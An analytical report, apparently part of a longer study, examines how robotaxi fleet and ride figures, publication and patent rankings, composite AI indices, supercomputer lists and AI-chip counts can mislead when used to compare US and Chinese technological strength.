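Counting cars would have put Cruise ahead of Waymo in San Francisco in the summer of 2023. Cruise told regulators it ran about 300 cars there at night and 100 by day, while Waymo had about 250 in all. Cruise had also opened in Phoenix, Austin and Houston, while Waymo served the public mainly in Phoenix and San Francisco.

On 2 October 2023 a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October and accused the company of withholding part of the crash video. *China And The U.S. Are Racing To Deploy Robotaxis* (Nedelea, 2025) recounts that the state called the cars unsafe for public operation and that Cruise stopped service everywhere. GM gave up on robotaxis in December 2024, after spending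 more than $10 billion. Fleet and city counts had shown how fast Cruise was expanding, but not whether regulators would let it continue.

A larger failure followed in China on the evening of 31 March 2026, when between 80 and 100 Apollo Go cars stopped on main roads in Wuhan, according to 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), published a hundred days later. The cars had lost their connection to Baidu's cloud servers, and their fallback was to stop where they were. Some passengers waited on elevated roads for almost two hours, and other drivers ran into stationary cars. Police reported no injuries.

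Apollo Go's largest driverless service, which covered 3,000 square kilometres in Wuhan, closed the next day. San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026) reports that China also stopped issuing new robotaxi permits for several months and resumed in July. According to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), service resumed in a few suburban districts of Wuhan in August, though users in one of them could open the app and find no car.

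Apollo Go's city count rose throughout, with Baidu reporting 28 cities in its second-quarter results and 30 by October. City counts show where a company is present, and companies rarely remove a city when their service there shrinks.

### What the operators report in 2026

The five companies publish different things, so most direct comparisons need an assumption somewhere.

| Operator | Cars | Rides | Cities |
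|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 3,500 in June, about 4,000 in October | Over 500,000 paid driverless rides a week | 15 in November |
| Apollo Go | Not published; about 3,500 by one account | No total for the third quarter | 30, including test sites |
| Pony.ai | Target of 3,500 by the end of 2026 | 23 per car per day in Shenzhen (February) | Target of over 20 |
| WeRide | Over 700 robotaxis in late 2025 | About 21 per car per day in China | Not comparable |
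| Tesla | 69 registered in Texas in June; over 300 Cybercabs in Austin in early October | Not published | At least eight |

The Apollo Go fleet, Pony.ai's targets, Waymo's 15 cities and Tesla's autumn figures come from 新浪网's *自动驾驶，还没有赢家* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site Sina. It also reports that the number of Cybercabs, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxis, grew about eightfold in Austin in the 30 days after early October. If so, Tesla, which Navigant ranked last in 2020, went from a few dozen registered cars in Texas to well over 2,000 in five months and now has one of the larger fleets. The number of passengers those cars carry is unknown.

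Apollo Go's 30 cities are at different stages of deployment. In London its cars carry safety operators and the company plans to admit the public in 2027, according to TechNode's *China's Robotaxi enters London for first time* (2026). It is still testing at Hong Kong's airport, while in Dubai and Shenzhen it sells driverless rides. 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026) describes city expansion as a funnel that runs from a test permit to carrying passengers, then to driverless paid service, and finally to cars that cover their own running costs. Counting every city that has entered the first stage hides how few reach the last. Apollo Go announced in 2025 that its cars had reached the last stage in Wuhan, but service there then closed.

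Mileage totals can also combine supervised and driverless driving. In its results for the second quarter of 2026, Baidu reported over 350 million autonomous kilometres since its service began, of which over 240 million were driverless. An employee was in the car for the rest, almost a third of the total.

Cumulative totals can also be mistaken for annual ones. Apollo Go gave 2.2 million driverless rides in the second quarter of 2025, or about 170,000 a week. Nedelea adds that this brought the "annual total" to over 14 million, but a full year at that pace would be about 9 million. The 14 million must be every ride since the service began. A cumulative total cannot fall, even in a quarter when service stops in the largest city.

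Distance driven in a period is the best basis for comparing the two largest operators. Apollo Go's fleet covered about 34 million kilometres worldwide in the third quarter of 2026 (杨, 2026, *百度Q3财报*). Waymo covered about 54 million kilometres (33.3 million miles) in California alone. Wuhan's closure explains part of the difference. If Apollo Go really has 3,500 cars, each averaged 106 kilometres a day, compared with up to 280 for Waymo's cars in California, so many of Apollo Go's cars were probably parked.

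National totals are even harder to compare. Nedelea judged in November 2025 that Chinese companies together gave more rides than American ones. At the time, Waymo reported 250,000 rides a week and Apollo Go 170,000, so Pony.ai and WeRide would have had to give more than 80,000 between them. They had about 950 cars in total, so each car would have had to give about 12 rides a day, which is possible only if nearly all of the cars were in service.

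### Rides per car per day

Utilisation is easier to compare across companies of different sizes. In mid-2026 Waymo gave about 500,000 paid rides a week with 3,500 cars:

500,000 ÷ 7 ÷ 3,500 ≈ 20 rides per car per day

凤凰网's *中国无人出租车的迪拜热战* (2026) reports that Dubai's transport authority published the same kinds of figures in August 2026 for all the robotaxi companies in the city. Of 144 cars, 48 were active, and together they gave about 50 rides a day, or about one per active car and one every three days per car in the fleet. The total of 7,613 rides supports the daily figure, since it averages 54 a day from 31 March, when WeRide began selling driverless rides there.

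| Fleet | Cars | Rides per day | Rides per car per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, all cities, mid-2026 | 3,500 | about 71,000 | 20 |
| Waymo, California, September 2026 | over 2,100 | about 51,000 | up to 24 |
| Dubai, all cars, August 2026 | 144 | about 50 | 0.35 |
| Dubai, active cars only | 48 | about 50 | 1 |

*4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) uses a Bloomberg estimate for the California fleet because Waymo doesn't publish its number of cars by city. The Dubai comparison is partly unfair to the companies because their cars could work only in limited areas and between fixed stops. The low number therefore reflects the rules and the young market as well as the service.

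Waymo has never published how many of its cars are active. If only a third were, as in Dubai, each would have to give 61 rides a day, or one every 24 minutes around the clock with no time to charge, so most of the fleet must be active. The Chinese companies' averages of 21 and 23 daily rides per car are close to Waymo's, but each company chooses which cars to include.

Utilisation is easy to miscalculate when ride counts and fleet sizes come from different dates. In December 2025 S&P Global Mobility, a forecasting firm, reported that Waymo had about 2,500 cars and provided more than 250,000 rides a week, which implies 14 rides per car a day. But Waymo had announced that ride figure in the spring, when it had 1,500 cars and the average was 24. Companies announce round-number milestones and don't update them for months while the fleet grows.

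Even a correct ride count is a poor measure of how efficiently a fleet works. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Waymo's California miles rose by 18% while its rides fell by 3%. The share of miles driven with nobody aboard rose from 41.1% to 47.9%. Hubbard suggests that the fleet had grown faster than demand, cars were exploring new territory, and the service was still recovering from a pause in freeway driving. An analyst who tracked only miles would have reported strong growth in a quarter when rides fell. September, the last month of the quarter, had a record 1,528,823 rides.

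Growth percentages without a base are even less useful. Baidu said driverless orders in Shenzhen rose by about 170% in the third quarter, but it did not publish the number of cars, the rides per car or the revenue. As 虎嗅网 points out, outsiders cannot tell whether the cars got busier or Baidu added more of them.

Some rides also bring in more revenue than others. Pony.ai's cars in Shenzhen each brought in 338 yuan a day from 23 rides, or about 15 yuan (two dollars) per ride. WeRide earned more than 90% of its robotaxi revenue outside China in the third quarter, though its busiest reported fleet is in China. A few thousand rides in Abu Dhabi may therefore earn it more than a much larger number in Guangzhou. Neither company was profitable overall.

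### The Autnmy AI index

In June 2026 the research firm Autnmy AI tried to combine all this into one ranking of robotaxi companies. Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* reports that the firm's algorithm scores each company from 0 to 100 on six factors: autonomous operations, scale, revenue, commercial partnerships, manufacturing and safety transparency. The first three make up 70% of the score. Waymo came first, followed by three Chinese companies, Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide, whose progress one of the firm's founders called "a wake-up call". Tesla came fifth.

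The weights favour companies that already sell driverless rides, which is a sensible correction to the 2017 rankings. However, a company can neglect safety reporting with little effect on its score. Suppose the last three factors count for 10% each, and two companies both score 60 on partnerships and manufacturing. Company A scores 90 on each of the first three factors but zero on safety transparency, because it publishes no safety data. Company B scores 70 on each of the first three and 100 on safety transparency. Company A still ranks higher, with 75 points to Company B's 71.

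A: 0.7 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.1 × 0 = 75

B: 0.7 × 70 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.1 × 100 = 71

The secretive company comes out ahead. The choice of weights decides close contests, as it does in composite indices of national AI strength. Here it would also decide Tesla's place, because giving more weight to manufacturing would raise a company that can build cars in very large numbers.

The index depends on what companies disclose. Axios first reported that Waymo had 250,000 weekly rides and 1,500 cars, but those figures were a year out of date, and it corrected them to more than 500,000 rides and 3,500 cars. Autnmy AI has a worse problem with Apollo Go, because Baidu doesn't publish the service's fleet size.

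### Safety data

American data on safety are far from complete, but the public can check them. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving, and it publishes the reports. California adds quarterly figures from the operators. Waymo reported 201 collisions there in the third quarter of 2026, counting any contact, however minor, down from 291 in the second. That is 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters of comparable data. The rate per ride also fell, by 29%, so extra miles driven without passengers don't explain all of the improvement.

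Waymo also publishes its own comparisons with human drivers. Counterpoint Research considers them transparent but notes that the company is assessing itself.

China has no comparable public series. In November 2026 Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, told a business summit that robotaxis' safety record was about ten times as good as that of human drivers. Neither 凤凰网's *李彦宏：自动驾驶安全性约为人类司机10倍* (2026) nor Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026) gives data to support the claim. After the Wuhan failure, city officials promised to publish their findings, but by September Baidu had not disclosed the cause.

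Li may have meant crashes of every kind, but if he meant deaths, no fleet has driven far enough to prove his claim. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was as safe as American drivers. Showing that it was ten times safer would take 2.75 billion miles. Apollo Go has driven 240 million driverless kilometres, or about 150 million miles.

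China is tightening its rules with a mandatory national standard, published in July 2026, that takes effect in July 2027. The draft required cars to handle a lost connection on their own instead of relying on remote staff, which directly addresses the Wuhan failure. But the standard sets conditions for entering the market, and meeting them will not necessarily produce public crash statistics.

### Claims of a Chinese lead in American debates

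American officials and companies have used China's progress to argue for looser federal rules. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the country was "in a race with China to out-innovate" when he announced a new framework for automated vehicles in April 2025. Waymo and Tesla executives made a similar argument to the Senate Commerce Committee in February 2026. S&P Global Mobility wrote that China's services "outpace the US", partly because it forecast sales of 375,000 autonomous vehicles in mainland China in 2035 and 85,000 in the United States. Sales forecasts for 2035 aren't evidence that China leads today.

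The main legislative fight is over exemptions from federal safety standards. These standards were written for human drivers, so a vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals violates them, and a manufacturer can get exemptions for only 2,500 such vehicles a year. In 2017, the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have raised the limit in steps to 100,000, but the Senate never voted on its own version. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would raise the limit to 90,000, require companies to prepare a documented safety case, and stop states from setting their own performance rules. A House subcommittee advanced it in February 2026. A separate proposal, the AV Safety Data Act, would write federal crash reporting into law and add data such as miles driven and unplanned stops.

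The limit holds back some companies, such as Amazon's Zoox, which builds cars without driver controls and has a factory that can assemble more than 10,000 a year. But Waymo's cars have steering wheels, so its fleet could grow from 1,500 to about 4,000 in a year and a half under the existing rules. The ride counts don't indicate that the limit put the United States behind China.

Supporters of the bill have a better argument about the future, when purpose-built cars may become the cheapest to make and Chinese companies may well be strong competitors. Waymo already buys its newest vans from Zeekr, a brand of the Chinese carmaker Geely, so part of the American lead in rides depends on Chinese manufacturing. But a Commerce Department rule of January 2025 bars Chinese self-driving software from new cars in the United States, starting with the 2027 model year. Chinese operators therefore can't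 take Waymo's home market, whatever Congress does about exemptions, and will compete with Waymo in places such as London and the Gulf.

Commentators in China see the race the other way round. The Sina article complains that American companies are adding miles while Chinese companies wait for permits, and that a year's delay in approvals sets back fleets, data and costs by a year. It concludes that no company has a significant lead.

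## Publication and patent rankings as forecasts of industrial strength

Bosch, Audi and Continental led the 2017 ranking of autonomous-driving patents, but none of them runs a leading robotaxi service today. Governments still use papers and patents to forecast which country will lead in a technology, because research usually comes before products and analysts can easily count both for almost every country. The best-known ranking of this kind is the Critical Technology Tracker, which the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, launched in 2023.

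### How the Critical Technology Tracker works

ASPI chooses a list of technologies, such as electric batteries, drones and genetic engineering, and gathers five years of research papers on each. It counts how many of the most-cited 10 percent, which it calls high-impact papers, come from each country. It compares only papers of similar age, because older papers have had more time to collect citations.

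The latest update, *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (The Strategist, ASPI's commentary site, March 2026), covers 2021 to 2025. China ranked first in 69 of 74 technologies, up from 66 a year earlier. The three it gained were natural language processing (the branch of AI that deals with text and speech), genetic engineering, and nuclear medicine and radiotherapy, all of which the United States had led narrowly. According to Coughter, writing for the American non-profit SSTI, the United States led in 60 of 64 technologies from 2003 to 2007, and China led in 57 of the 64 from 2019 to 2023.

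ASPI also rates the risk that one country will monopolise a technology. The risk is high if the leader publishes more than three times as many high-impact papers as the runner-up and has at least eight of the world's top ten institutions in the field. China now meets both conditions in 41 technologies, including machine learning. "Monopoly" is a strong word for this, because publishing papers makes much of a country's knowledge available to anyone. The leader can't withhold that published knowledge the way a country that makes 93% of the world's polysilicon can cut off its customers.

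ASPI (2023) began its first report by warning that Western democracies were losing the global technological competition. The more careful 2026 update says that the tracker measures how intensively a country does research, not how advanced its technology currently is, and that this research effort points to the country's future level. The update gives no date for that level, which makes the claim hard to test.

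### What paper counts miss

Some of the tracker's results do not match industrial strength. Iran has overtaken the United States in high-impact research on biofuels, but the United States makes more biofuel than any other country. Japan ranks in the top five in only three of the 74 technologies, yet Japanese companies such as Tokyo Electron are among the main suppliers of chipmaking machines. Much of the knowledge in a mature industry belongs to engineers who improve products and processes without publishing papers.

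Secrecy distorts publication counts in AI too. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes the top American models as proprietary, while most of China's leading AI developers have openly published details of theirs. Part of China's new lead in natural language processing may therefore reflect a greater willingness to publish rather than greater knowledge.

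Publication rankings also depend on which venues they count. Ding (2023), in *China’s Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies*, told the same commission that claims of a Chinese lead in elite AI research tended to rely on journal articles. AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences, where the United States had produced more papers, with more citations, throughout the previous decade.

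### Patents and the RAND method

Schmid's method for RAND counts high-impact papers as ASPI does, but adds three metrics: collaboration between organisations, which tends to go with more influential research; patents, adjusted for quality; and the number of organisations that publish or patent in the field. The table gives Schmid's figures for AI in 2017 and 2018, with one row calculated from them.

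| Metric | United States | China | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-impact papers | 2,005 | 1,033 | United States |
| Collaborations between organisations | 173,624 | 108,316 | United States |
| Patents | 3,442 | 18,646 | China |
| Patents, adjusted for quality | 5,091 | 14,875 | China |
| Foreign filings of those patents (calculated) | about 4,500 | about 1,900 | United States |
| Organisations that publish | 5,302 | 3,142 | United States |
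| Organisations that patent | 241 | 1,584 | China |

The adjustment for quality uses the size of a "patent family", the number of countries in which an inventor has filed the same patent. Filing abroad costs money, so inventors are unlikely to do it for a weak patent. Schmid calculates

adjusted patents = patents × (country's average family size ÷ world average family size).

The average Chinese AI patent had a family size of 1.1, compared with 2.3 for the average American one. Adjusting for family size reduces China's lead from 5.4 to one to 2.9 to one. Schmid cites research that found that other patents cite American ones 2.25 times as often as Chinese ones, and weighting the raw counts by that figure similarly reduces China's lead to 2.4 to one.

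Counting only foreign filings reverses the order. A family size of 1.1 means that Chinese organisations made about 0.1 foreign filings per patent, or roughly 1,900 in all. American organisations made 1.3 per patent, or about 4,500. Even allowing for rounding, at least 85% of the Chinese patents must have been filed in only one country. This count may understate China's position, since a company with a huge home market has less reason to file abroad, but it is closer to what an analyst needs to forecast exports.

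A country's rank on collaboration also depends on the unit used. Schmid divides each country's collaborations by the number possible among all the organisations in the field. That number is the same for every country, so the ranking reflects total collaborations and favours countries with many researchers. Ranked by collaborations per article, the United States would come last of the nine countries in the study, with 13 to China's 16.

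### Did the research leader become the industrial leader?

The United States ranked first on three of Schmid's four metrics (papers, collaborations and organisations), and China ranked first on patents. In 2026 CAISI still found the best Chinese model behind the American frontier, so every metric except patents had correctly identified the country that would have the best models. However, the United States was already ahead in 2018, so assuming that it would stay ahead would have given the same correct answer.

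ASPI's historical data put the United States first in at least 60 of 64 technologies from 2003 to 2007. Chinese companies went on to dominate solar panels, and Huawei became the largest supplier of telecoms equipment, while American companies kept their lead in chip sales and AI models. Unless the few exceptions happened to be the industries where Chinese companies took over, the rankings could not have shown which industries the United States would lose, because it was first in nearly all of them. The same problem applies now that China is first in 69 of 74 technologies.

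Evidence on whole economies is also unfavourable to research counts. Ding cites a study by the economist Michelle Alexopoulos, which found that research spending and patenting rates were less closely related to later changes in productivity than were metrics of how widely information about new products and processes had spread.

Electric batteries are the strongest example in support of ASPI's claim. China ranks first in high-impact battery research, and Chinese companies, led by CATL and BYD, make most of the world's lithium-ion batteries. But this comparison covers only one date, and the growth of the industry may have led to the research. Battery makers pay for university laboratories and hire their graduates, and a country with a large battery industry has more scientists who work on batteries and cite each other's papers.

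The United States narrowly led research on natural language processing until the latest update, and American companies built the best language models. China now leads in papers, but its models are still behind. If a research lead comes before an industrial one, Chinese models should move ahead in the next several years. This will be a much better test of that idea than batteries.

A country may also do a great deal of research because its industry is weak. China has strong reasons to study advanced chips, since American export controls stop it from buying many of them. ASPI's 2024 review of two decades of data has a chapter on how China's research lead relates to its capability. According to the chapter's title, China is sometimes ahead and at other times trying to catch up. A paper count alone doesn't show which is the case.

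### Ding's argument for counting diffusion

Ding prefers diffusion metrics because a country's ability to produce inventions that are new to the world (innovation capacity) differs from its ability to spread inventions through its economy (diffusion capacity). The difference matters most for general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which can improve almost every industry. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Ding argues that economic leadership goes to the country that spreads such a technology most widely.

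His historical cases come from three industrial revolutions, which Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, summarise in a set of reviews:

- In the first, Britain had many mechanical and civil engineers, whom trade associations connected with scientists and entrepreneurs, so factories across the country could mechanise.
- In the second, Germany made the celebrated discoveries in chemistry, but the United States spread machine tools and interchangeable parts across its industries and pulled ahead in productivity.
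- In the third, Japan led in consumer electronics, but computers spread faster and more widely through the American economy, which then had a productivity boom in the 1990s.

Ding also cites the Soviet Union as a cautionary example. In a South China Morning Post interview reposted in Climateer Investing's *China vs. USA* (2026), he says the country was a leading innovator in electricity, but that the United States had spread electricity most widely by 1970.

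Ding sorted the indicators in the Global Innovation Index, a yearly ranking by the UN's World Intellectual Property Organization, into two groups. One covers innovation, including the quality of a country's top three universities and the research spending of its top three firms. The other covers diffusion, including the links between businesses and universities. In the 2020 edition, China's average world rank on the innovation indicators was 13.8, about two places behind the United States at 11.9. On the diffusion indicators, China averaged 47.2, about 20 places behind the United States at 26.9. China also ranked 83rd in a 2017 index of access to information technology, 67 places behind the United States.

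Ding sorted the indicators himself and averaged their ranks, which gives every indicator the same weight. The American rank also falls by 15 places, which suggests that small rich countries do well on the diffusion indicators. Still, a gap of 20 places is too large for one or two doubtful choices to explain.

China looks strong in AI education when measured by its number of computer science graduates, but in 2020 and 2021 only 29 Chinese universities employed at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, compared with 159 American universities.

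Ding limits his claim to long-run economic growth. He told the commission that innovation metrics may be the right way to judge prestige, military power or control over supply chains. So Ding and ASPI do not always disagree, since China could spread AI through its economy slowly and still control the supply of batteries or drones.

### The critics and Ding's later view

Daniel Drezner and colleagues mostly accept Ding's history but doubt that analysts can use it to forecast. Drezner's main objection is that the theory works only in hindsight, because nobody knows in advance which technologies will turn out to be general-purpose. He adds that the benefits take decades to arrive, longer than any politician will wait. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen want Ding to specify beforehand which training systems work, instead of inferring this from the countries that succeeded. They also point out that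 countries depend on foreign platforms and supply chains, so diffusion isn't only a domestic matter.

David Kang thinks Japan failed to overtake the United States for simpler reasons, namely that it had fewer people and did not reform its economy. He puts Japan's population at about a third of America's, though in 1990 it was about half. China has four times as many people as the United States, so it could match the American economy with a quarter of the output per person. Victor Seow asks what counts as successful uptake and who decides, and these questions apply to every adoption figure.

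Ding replies to Drezner that researchers can spot general-purpose technologies early, for example by counting how many patent classes use a technology's vocabulary. He argues against Kang that national power depends on both the size of an economy and its efficiency. Japan's challenge was real because it reached about 85% of American output per person and 71% of American total output in the early 1990s. China's total output is currently around 65% of America's. Ding concedes to Wei and Solingen that he has not specified which institutions work best.

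Ding says the productivity gains from electricity took four decades to appear. If AI takes as long, his theory cannot be tested on it until at least the middle of the century. He also draws on only three main cases, and he knew the results when he chose them.

In late May 2026 Ding still saw a diffusion deficit in China. In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his ChinAI newsletter, he wrote that Chinese businesses adopted cloud computing at half the American rate. The American AI company Anthropic had argued in a paper that armies could field new AI capabilities within weeks, and Ding replied that electricity took decades to change armies. He also described an OpenAI experiment in which AI wrote all the code for a product, and the three engineers in charge for a time spent every Friday cleaning up the results. Reorganising a whole economy around such tools would take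 much longer.

He was also sceptical of reports in early 2025 that Chinese hospitals and local governments were rapidly adopting models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Many had bought "all-in-one machines", computers with a model already installed. ChinAI's *China's Compute Year in Review*, citing the Chinese outlet Leiphone, reports that these machines went out of fashion within four months. Some ran only smaller versions of the model, and owners struggled to update the software without new hardware.

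Others think that diffusion now favours China. The commission's *Two Loops* paper describes a Chinese strategy of open models and rapid use across the economy, though it does not settle whether China prefers this approach or has adopted it because it lacks advanced chips. Some of Ding's evidence is also out of date. In 2023 he listed industrial robots among the technologies that Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt, but that year China installed 51.1% of the world's new industrial robots. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* agrees that Chinese cloud adoption is fairly low, but warns that different digital metrics imply contradictory definitions of diffusion.

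The disagreement depends largely on whether AI will spread as slowly as electricity did. One reader of the newsletter objected that Ding hardly considered the chance that AI would improve massively and quickly. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI might drive its own spread because it can replace the workers who would otherwise have to adopt it. If so, the historical cases would be a poor guide to timing, and the quality of a country's best models would matter more than Ding allows.

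### Re-weighting a composite index

An analyst who can't decide between innovation and diffusion may combine both in a composite index. A panel of experts set the weights for Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, which produced the 2024 ranking with the United States far ahead. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) groups the indicators into eight pillars and also gives separate scores for innovation, economic competitiveness, and policy and public engagement. Singapore ranks higher when the indicators are measured per person. Users can change the weights on Stanford HAI's website.

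Li and Yin (2025), in *Quantifying the AI Gap*, score the United States at 68.1 and China at 59.4 across seven dimensions of AI development, and publish enough detail to recompute the scores by hand with different weights. For each indicator, they set a low and a high anchor, such as a policy target, and score a country by its position between them. The table converts their points into scores out of 100 for each dimension and then applies three sets of weights. The first is Li and Yin's own. The second moves the weight for policy to social impact, which covers how widely people use AI. The third also moves half the weight for research to social impact.

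| Dimension | US score | China score | Published weights | Policy moved to social impact | Half of research moved too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 56.5 | 51.5 | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Industry and economy | 74.0 | 56.0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Technical performance | 86.0 | 66.5 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Education and talent | 60.2 | 58.1 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| AI for science | 71.5 | 69.1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
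| Policy and governance | 89.0 | 53.0 | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Social impact | 41.0 | 70.0 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| **US total** | | | 68.1 | 63.4 | 61.8 |
| **China total** | | | 59.4 | 61.1 | 63.0 |

Across the three sets of weights, the American lead shrinks from 8.7 points to 2.3 and then becomes a Chinese lead of 1.1. The third set is roughly what someone who agreed with Ding might choose, since it favours use over invention. Ding would expect it to favour the United States, because he thinks AI will spread faster there. China's lead depends on what Li and Yin count as social impact, which includes mobile payments and industrial robots as well as AI. The American lead on policy is just as debatable, because it is partly based on a rapid increase in federal and state legislative activity, and more bills do not necessarily mean better rules.

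Changing the weights doesn't always change the leader. If all seven dimensions count equally, the United States leads by 68.3 to 60.6. If the weight on social impact rises and the other weights shrink in proportion, China takes the lead only once social impact reaches about 31% of the total. Schmid notes that Tortoise Media tested the weights in another composite, its Global AI Index, and found the ranking very stable.

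Li and Yin also score seven regions of China separately. The region around Shanghai scores highest at 40.0, far below the national score of 59.4. An average of the regional scores could not exceed 40.0, so the national score is probably based on totals, such as the number of patents or the amount of investment, which would give a country points just for being large.

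## Compute stocks: from supercomputer rankings to AI chips

Most composite indices of AI strength include computing power, and for years the simplest way to compare countries was to count their supercomputers, as Castro and McLaughlin did for their 2021 index. Such counts come from the TOP500 list of the world's 500 fastest machines, which computer scientists have published twice a year since 1993. To get a machine listed, its operator runs Linpack, a test of how fast the machine solves a huge set of linear equations, and submits the result. The usual unit is the petaflop/s, a million billion calculations per second. An exaflop/s is 1,000 petaflop/s.

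### Three alarms

In 2002 Japan's Earth Simulator, a climate-modelling machine, ran Linpack at 0.036 petaflop/s, almost five times as fast as the American computer that had led the list. CBS News' *Supercomputer Shatters Speed Mark* cited a report that it matched the 20 fastest American computers combined. Jack Dongarra, who helps run the list, compared the shock to that of the Soviet satellite Sputnik and spoke of a "Computenik". By October he was calmer, and titled a talk to an American government committee *It's a Sign, Not a Race* (2002). The Earth Simulator stayed first until November 2004, when IBM's Blue Gene/L ran twice as fast, according to Network Computing's *U.S. Wins In Supercomputer Wars* (2004).

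China first topped the TOP500 list of supercomputers in November 2010 with Tianhe-1A. Two months later, in his State of the Union address (excerpt reprinted by the American Institute of Physics), President Obama cited "the world's fastest computer" as an example of how hard other countries were competing.

The third alarm led to a forecast that is easier to check. In June 2016 China's Sunway TaihuLight reached 93 petaflop/s, nearly three times the previous record, using processors designed and made in China. The National Security Agency and the Department of Energy then gathered about 60 specialists. *U.S. Leadership in High Performance Computing (HPC)* (2016), their report, warned that losing the lead would harm weapons design and the wider economy. The group thought the United States was extremely likely to lose its lead if it did nothing new, and many expected China to lead as early as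 2020.

In June 2021 Japan's Fugaku was first on the Top500 list, and American machines together reached 856.8 petaflop/s against 445.3 for Chinese ones, according to insideHPC's *Fugaku Stays on Top of Top500 Supercomputer List* (2021). But The Next Platform, a trade news site, reported later that year that two Chinese machines, which China had not submitted to the list, had each passed an exaflop/s on Linpack before any other country's. Adding at least 1,000 petaflop/s for each gives China at least 2,445, nearly three times the American total. The specialists' forecast was therefore probably about a year early, but anyone who relied on the list would have thought it plainly wrong.

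### How the Chinese machines left the list

The number of Chinese machines was never a good guide to China's strength, even when China submitted them all.

| List | Chinese machines | American machines | American speed ÷ Chinese speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 227 | 118 | 1.2 |
| November 2019, fastest 100 only | 9 | 39 | 2.8 |
| June 2021 | 186 | 123 | 1.9 |
| Mid-2022 | 173 | 126 | |
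| June 2026 | 30 | 162 | |

HPCwire's *Top500 US Maintains Performance Lead Arm Tops Green500* (2019) gives the 2019 figures and explains that most of the Chinese machines belonged to internet and cloud companies. TOP500's *Still Waiting for Exascale* gives the 2021 counts, and the Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026) gives those for 2026.

HPCwire reported in 2019 that China was withholding one or two machines from the supercomputer rankings for political reasons. In April 2021 the United States put seven Chinese supercomputing bodies on an export blacklist for supporting the military (Thompson Hine, *BIS Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Entities to Entity List*, 2021). A year later a Chinese scientist told the South China Morning Post (*China’s supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*) that research centres had stopped submitting results because of trade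 frictions. A state tabloid wrote that companies that did well in the rankings risked sanctions. Because a high place had become risky, the rankings lost the machines that mattered most.

China returned to the TOP500 list in June 2026, when LineShine, in Shenzhen, took first place with 2.198 exaflop/s, ahead of the American El Capitan at 1.809. Experts told Reuters (*China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer*, 2026) that China probably wanted recognition for its home-made chips. By November no other large Chinese machine had joined the list (TOP500, 2026).

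### Linpack speed and leadership in AI

Japan led the TOP500 list of supercomputers in 2002 and 2021. China, Japan and the United States took turns leading it between 2010 and 2017, with China ahead for most of that time. Yet neither Japan nor China has built the best AI models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) uses a database of more than 500 AI supercomputers. In that database, the United States had about 75% of total performance in April 2025 and China had 15%, while the shares of Japan, Germany and Britain had become marginal.

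Companies built most of the large AI machines, and few companies run Linpack. Pilz and colleagues judged that Colossus, the data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI, was probably already more powerful than El Capitan. Linpack also differs from AI work in using 64-bit numbers, which keep about 16 significant digits. AI models work well with 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers, which chips can process much faster. A related test allows lower precision for part of the work. On that test El Capitan ran 9.2 times as fast as on Linpack, but LineShine, which has no AI chips, ran only 3.6 times as fast and fell to fourth place, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026).

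In 2019 the United States led in speed among the fastest 100 supercomputers, which matched the naive guess, but China led in the number of machines. Some analysts still used these measures to judge AI strength. In Brookings' *How countries are leveraging computing power*, four of the ten inputs measured the number, size and speed of each country's supercomputers, so the same machines counted four times. The United States and China both scored in the 94th percentile for technology and research.

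The best evidence in the list's favour comes from *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov, 2025). Countries with more supercomputing capacity on the list between 1995 and 2024 published more breakthrough papers that combined AI with supercomputers. This is only a correlation, and large, rich countries tend to have more of both.

### How analysts count a country's AI chips

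Analysts now estimate AI compute from sales of chips, which they convert into a common unit, the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022. For each type of chip the calculation is

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (speed of the chip ÷ speed of an H100).

Epoch AI compares chips by their peak speed with 8-bit numbers. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. If a chip can't use 8-bit numbers, Epoch uses its 16-bit speed instead. Chips that support both usually run about twice as fast at 8 bits, so a chip limited to 16 bits counts for roughly half as much as it would if Epoch compared all chips at 16 bits.

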